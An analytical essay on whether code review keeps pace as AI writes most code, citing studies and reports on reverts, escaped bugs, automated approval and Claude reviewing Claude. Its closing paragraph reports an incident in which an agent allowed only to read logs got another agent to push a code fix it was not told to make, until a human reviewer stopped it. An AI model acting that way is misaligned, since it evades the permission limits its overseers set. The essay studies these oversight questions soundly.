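Changes that received written comments also stayed slow to merge. Before volume rose sharply, the slowest tenth of these changes took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge. That figure peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. The company's overall merge times recovered sooner because a growing share of changes merged without written comments.

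### Why steady reverts prove little

The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. He and colleagues also checked whether authors had to repair AI-written changes soon after merging them. Authors were about five percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository in the week after an AI-written change than in the week after one of their other changes. But they were also about five points more likely to open a new feature, so they seem to have been busier in general.

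The researchers read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and they are right not to claim more. If AI reviewers had started approving large numbers of changes that immediately broke the product, developers would have had to undo them. Neither measure would detect defects that stay hidden for months. Authors opened a bug fix within a week of nearly half of all changes, but the follow-up check doesn't show whether a fix repaired the earlier change or something unrelated in the same repository.

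The number of failures can also grow while the share of changes that developers revert stays steady. If they revert 1% of changes both before and after a 3.1-fold rise in volume, they revert 3.1 times as many. And the company may have let AI write its safer changes, which would make AI-written code look better than it is.

A less reassuring result is that as developers used more AI, their bug-fix pull requests rose 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. Developers may have been fixing old bugs they never had time for, or new ones. Part of the rise may also come from labelling, because He and colleagues identified fixes mainly from pull request titles, and AI writes more regular titles than people do. Without the company's bug tracker, the researchers couldn't tell which explanation was right.

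Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller increase could be due to chance. The older code was therefore an easier test of whether checking keeps up. If that code has more hidden dependencies, the company doesn't yet know what will happen when AI changes it as quickly as the newer code.

### Anthropic's account of its own code

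Anthropic sells the model that writes its code, so it has an interest in a good result, but it also has data that nobody else can collect. Its *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

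The evidence on quality is weaker. Many staff believe Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026, though Anthropic says they don't all agree. In May 2026, another copy of Claude rated 76% of Claude's sessions on the most open-ended tasks as successful, up 50 percentage points in six months. The copy doing the rating may have missed the same silent failures as the copy doing the work.

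Anthropic reported in March that the share of code changes receiving substantive review comments had risen from 16% to 54% after it introduced its AI reviewer. At the unnamed company, written comments became rarer, but He and colleagues counted only comments by people. Anthropic's figure predates much of the growth in its code. When the company published it, engineers' output had tripled over the previous year, and the eightfold figure came three months later. The increase in comments at Anthropic could mean that reviewers were finding a larger share of the defects, that there were more defects to find, or both.

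Anthropic looked at the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, its chat website, and found that an automated review of every change would have caught about a third of them before release. As in the test of Sashiko, the existing checks had missed all of these bugs.

### Eight times the code, a third of the bugs caught

These figures fit into the formula for escaped defects. Suppose 100 bugs a year used to get past every check. With eight times as much code and the same defect density, 800 would get past the old checks. If the new reviewer caught a third of them, about 533 would still escape, 5.3 times as many as before. To keep the number of escaped bugs at 100, the reviewer would have to catch 700 of the 800, or 87.5%.

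This example illustrates how hard it is to keep the number of bugs that escape review from rising. It is not an estimate of how many bugs Anthropic releases, and every number in it could be far off.

Anthropic says the eightfold increase in lines of code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would without AI, and the company thinks even that was somewhat high. If code that matters grew only fourfold, escapes would rise 2.7-fold, and holding them level would require a catch rate of 75%. But the eightfold figure is per engineer, so total code would grow by more than that if the number of engineers also grew.

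The one-third figure is based on past bugs, most of which were written by people. OpenAI's reviewer caught a smaller share of the issues in AI-written code than in human-written code, and Anthropic's might too. But newer models are better reviewers, as the CRBugBench results showed.

Defect density may also have changed. With a third of the bugs caught, the number of missed bugs would stay level if density fell to about 19% of its old value (8 × 0.19 × 2/3 is about 1). Staff who rate Claude's code as equal to human code are not reporting a drop that large.

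Finally, the calculation doesn't account for changes in the other checks. Claude now tests its code and has a second agent read it before anyone opens a pull request, which should remove some defects earlier. But people with eight times as much code to approve probably read each line less carefully.

### Newer figures

Anthropic (2026) reports that merged changes rose from about 2,500 a day in May to more than 30,000 in September. The September figure seems to be for the busiest day rather than a typical one. Willison (2026) writes in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* that the company's chart shows about 17,000 a day in early September and a peak of 30,401 on September 9.

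Even 17,000 a day is nearly seven times the figure for May. If the changes were as large and as buggy as before, the share of defects that escape would have to fall by the same factor in about four months to keep the number of escaped defects constant. But Anthropic moved to a new review system between May and July, and a change in the new system may contain less code than an old pull request.

The best evidence that checking has kept pace comes from the team that builds Claude Code, which has its own repository. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) reports that merged pull requests more than doubled between June and September, while the share that developers had to revert fell by more than 40%. If those figures were exactly double and 40%, the number of reverts would have risen by 20% (2 × 0.6 = 1.2), which is close to the demanding standard of no increase. The team achieved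 this in three months, during which the models were also improving.

Reverts are no better a measure here than at the unnamed company, though. The team can also undo mistakes with flags, switches that turn a feature off without removing its code, and it releases many features behind them. If developers rely more on flags, reverts will fall even if just as many features fail.

### Deciding what people read

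Wang describes human time as the scarce resource. The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author, as long as reverts and incidents don't rise. It tracks how many people approve each change and how long it waits for their approval.

The team runs several automatic checks before any human review. After the tests, agents search each pull request for bugs, and other agents vote on whether each finding is real. A separate review looks for security problems. An unresolved finding from either review blocks the merge. A classifier then rates the risk of the change, which determines whether zero, one or two people must approve it. Changes to some parts of the code, such as billing and the program that installs updates, always need a person's approval. Anthropic employees use new features before customers do, which gives the team another chance to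 notice problems.

This is a big step from March, when Anthropic said its AI reviewer wouldn't approve pull requests because that was "still a human call". In July, members of the team told Willison they still reviewed critical changes by hand but relied more and more on automated review for the product's outer layers.

Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of security, describes other company-wide controls in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*. Some codebases keep strict human approval. Elsewhere, the system logs the reasons for every automatic approval, and people check a sample weighted towards riskier changes. A new AI reviewer starts in "shadow mode", in which people must approve its comments, and the security team tries to get malicious changes past it.

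Sampling can reveal a collapse in quality, but it is slow to detect a moderate decline. Suppose agents approve 10,000 changes a month, people read 200 of them at random, and 1% contain a serious mistake. The readers can expect to find two. If the rate doubles, they can expect four, but they would find four or more by chance about one month in seven even at the original rate. Weighting the sample towards risky changes finds more mistakes for the same effort, but is less likely to find those in changes the classifier wrongly labelled safe, which nobody else may have read.

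Intercom, another software company, also restricts automatic approval by size. *AI is approving our pull requests* reports that agents produce more than 93% of the pull requests in Intercom's two main codebases, and that AI approves over 19% with no human reviewer. The AI reviewer does not approve large changes and requests that they be split up. This is sensible because reviewers miss much more in larger changes. But small changes can be dangerous too. In one of Intercom's tests, the AI reviewer flagged a one-line edit to some text. The engineers assumed the reviewer was wrong until they saw that the new text contradicted a rule elsewhere in the program.

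He and colleagues describe less planning at the unnamed company, which began approving some changes automatically only late in the study. They recommend that companies decide in advance which changes can skip human review, set targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, and keep track of code that nobody reads.

That last recommendation matters because review, as Wang notes, helps a team understand its own code as well as find bugs. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the Claude Code team's claim that nobody keeps a complete picture of the codebase. That is normal in large programs, and people can still understand the parts they own. But a person who approves a risky change needs to know what else it could break, and will have had less practice at working that out if agents have reviewed most of the changes to the surrounding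 code.

### When every reviewer is Claude

Clinton says that Anthropic's review agents "do not share biases and blindspots" because each has its own narrow job. Narrow jobs help agents look for different things, but if all the agents run on Claude, they may still fail to recognise the same errors, and a vote among them would not catch those errors.

In *Claude Reviewing Claude* (2026), a developer who writes as paddo makes this criticism of the Claude Code team's process. The evidence comes from five weeks of the developer's own logs. On 51 occasions, a model from another company reviewed a change that Claude had already reviewed. On 29 of those, it found at least one serious bug that Claude then accepted as real. One bug counted a refund twice after a payment service timed out, and another let one user read a different user's files.

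The logs are a good reason for Anthropic to run the comparison on its own code, but they are weak evidence of how much it would gain. The 29 reviews cover only about ten changes, and 12 of the reviews are of one large pull request. Some of the bugs entered the code after Claude's review. Claude was also running at medium effort, and it's unclear from the logs what a second review by Claude would have found. As in Song's experiment, the gain may come partly from using a better reviewer rather than a different one.

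According to paddo, the Claude Code team turns every past incident into a test case and adopts a change to its AI reviewer only if the reviewer's score on those cases goes up. The test cases can't include bugs that nobody has noticed, so the score could keep rising while the reviewer still misses some kinds of bug. The team also stops the reviewer after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change, paddo reports, because one pull request had gone through more than 50 rounds overnight.

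### What the incident records show

Incidents would be a better test of these systems than reverts, but He and colleagues had no data on them. Anthropic doesn't seem to have published a count of incidents caused by new code that could be compared with the growth in the amount of code it produces.

Intercom has come closest. Its downtime from faulty code changes fell by 35% while deployments doubled, so downtime per deployment fell by about two-thirds. But downtime depends on both the number of failures and how long they last, and Intercom's engineers may have become quicker at undoing faulty changes. Downtime also excludes faults that leave the service running, such as a page that shows customers each other's data. AI approved fewer than one in five changes on its own, so automatic approval can't account for most of the improvement.

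Intercom's other figures are harder to interpret. Its pilot of just over 100 automatically approved changes produced no reverts, but at the 0.65% revert rate that Jellyfish found across companies, 100 changes would produce none about half the time. Intercom also reports that developers reverted 0.53% of AI-written changes to its backend (server-side) code and 5.39% of human-written ones. This tenfold difference is more likely to come from which changes people still write themselves than from the quality of the code. Since agents produce nearly all of Intercom's code, people may be writing mostly the unusual and urgent changes.

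Clinton describes a failure at Anthropic that a human reviewer caught. An agent that investigates outages had permission to read logs and write reports, but not to change code. After a model upgrade, it messaged another Claude agent that could write code and asked it to push a fix. Nobody had told the first agent to do this, and its own permissions did not prevent it. The change needed approval from a human reviewer, who stopped it. When Clinton's team sets limits on what an agent can do, it now also considers which other agents that agent can reach.
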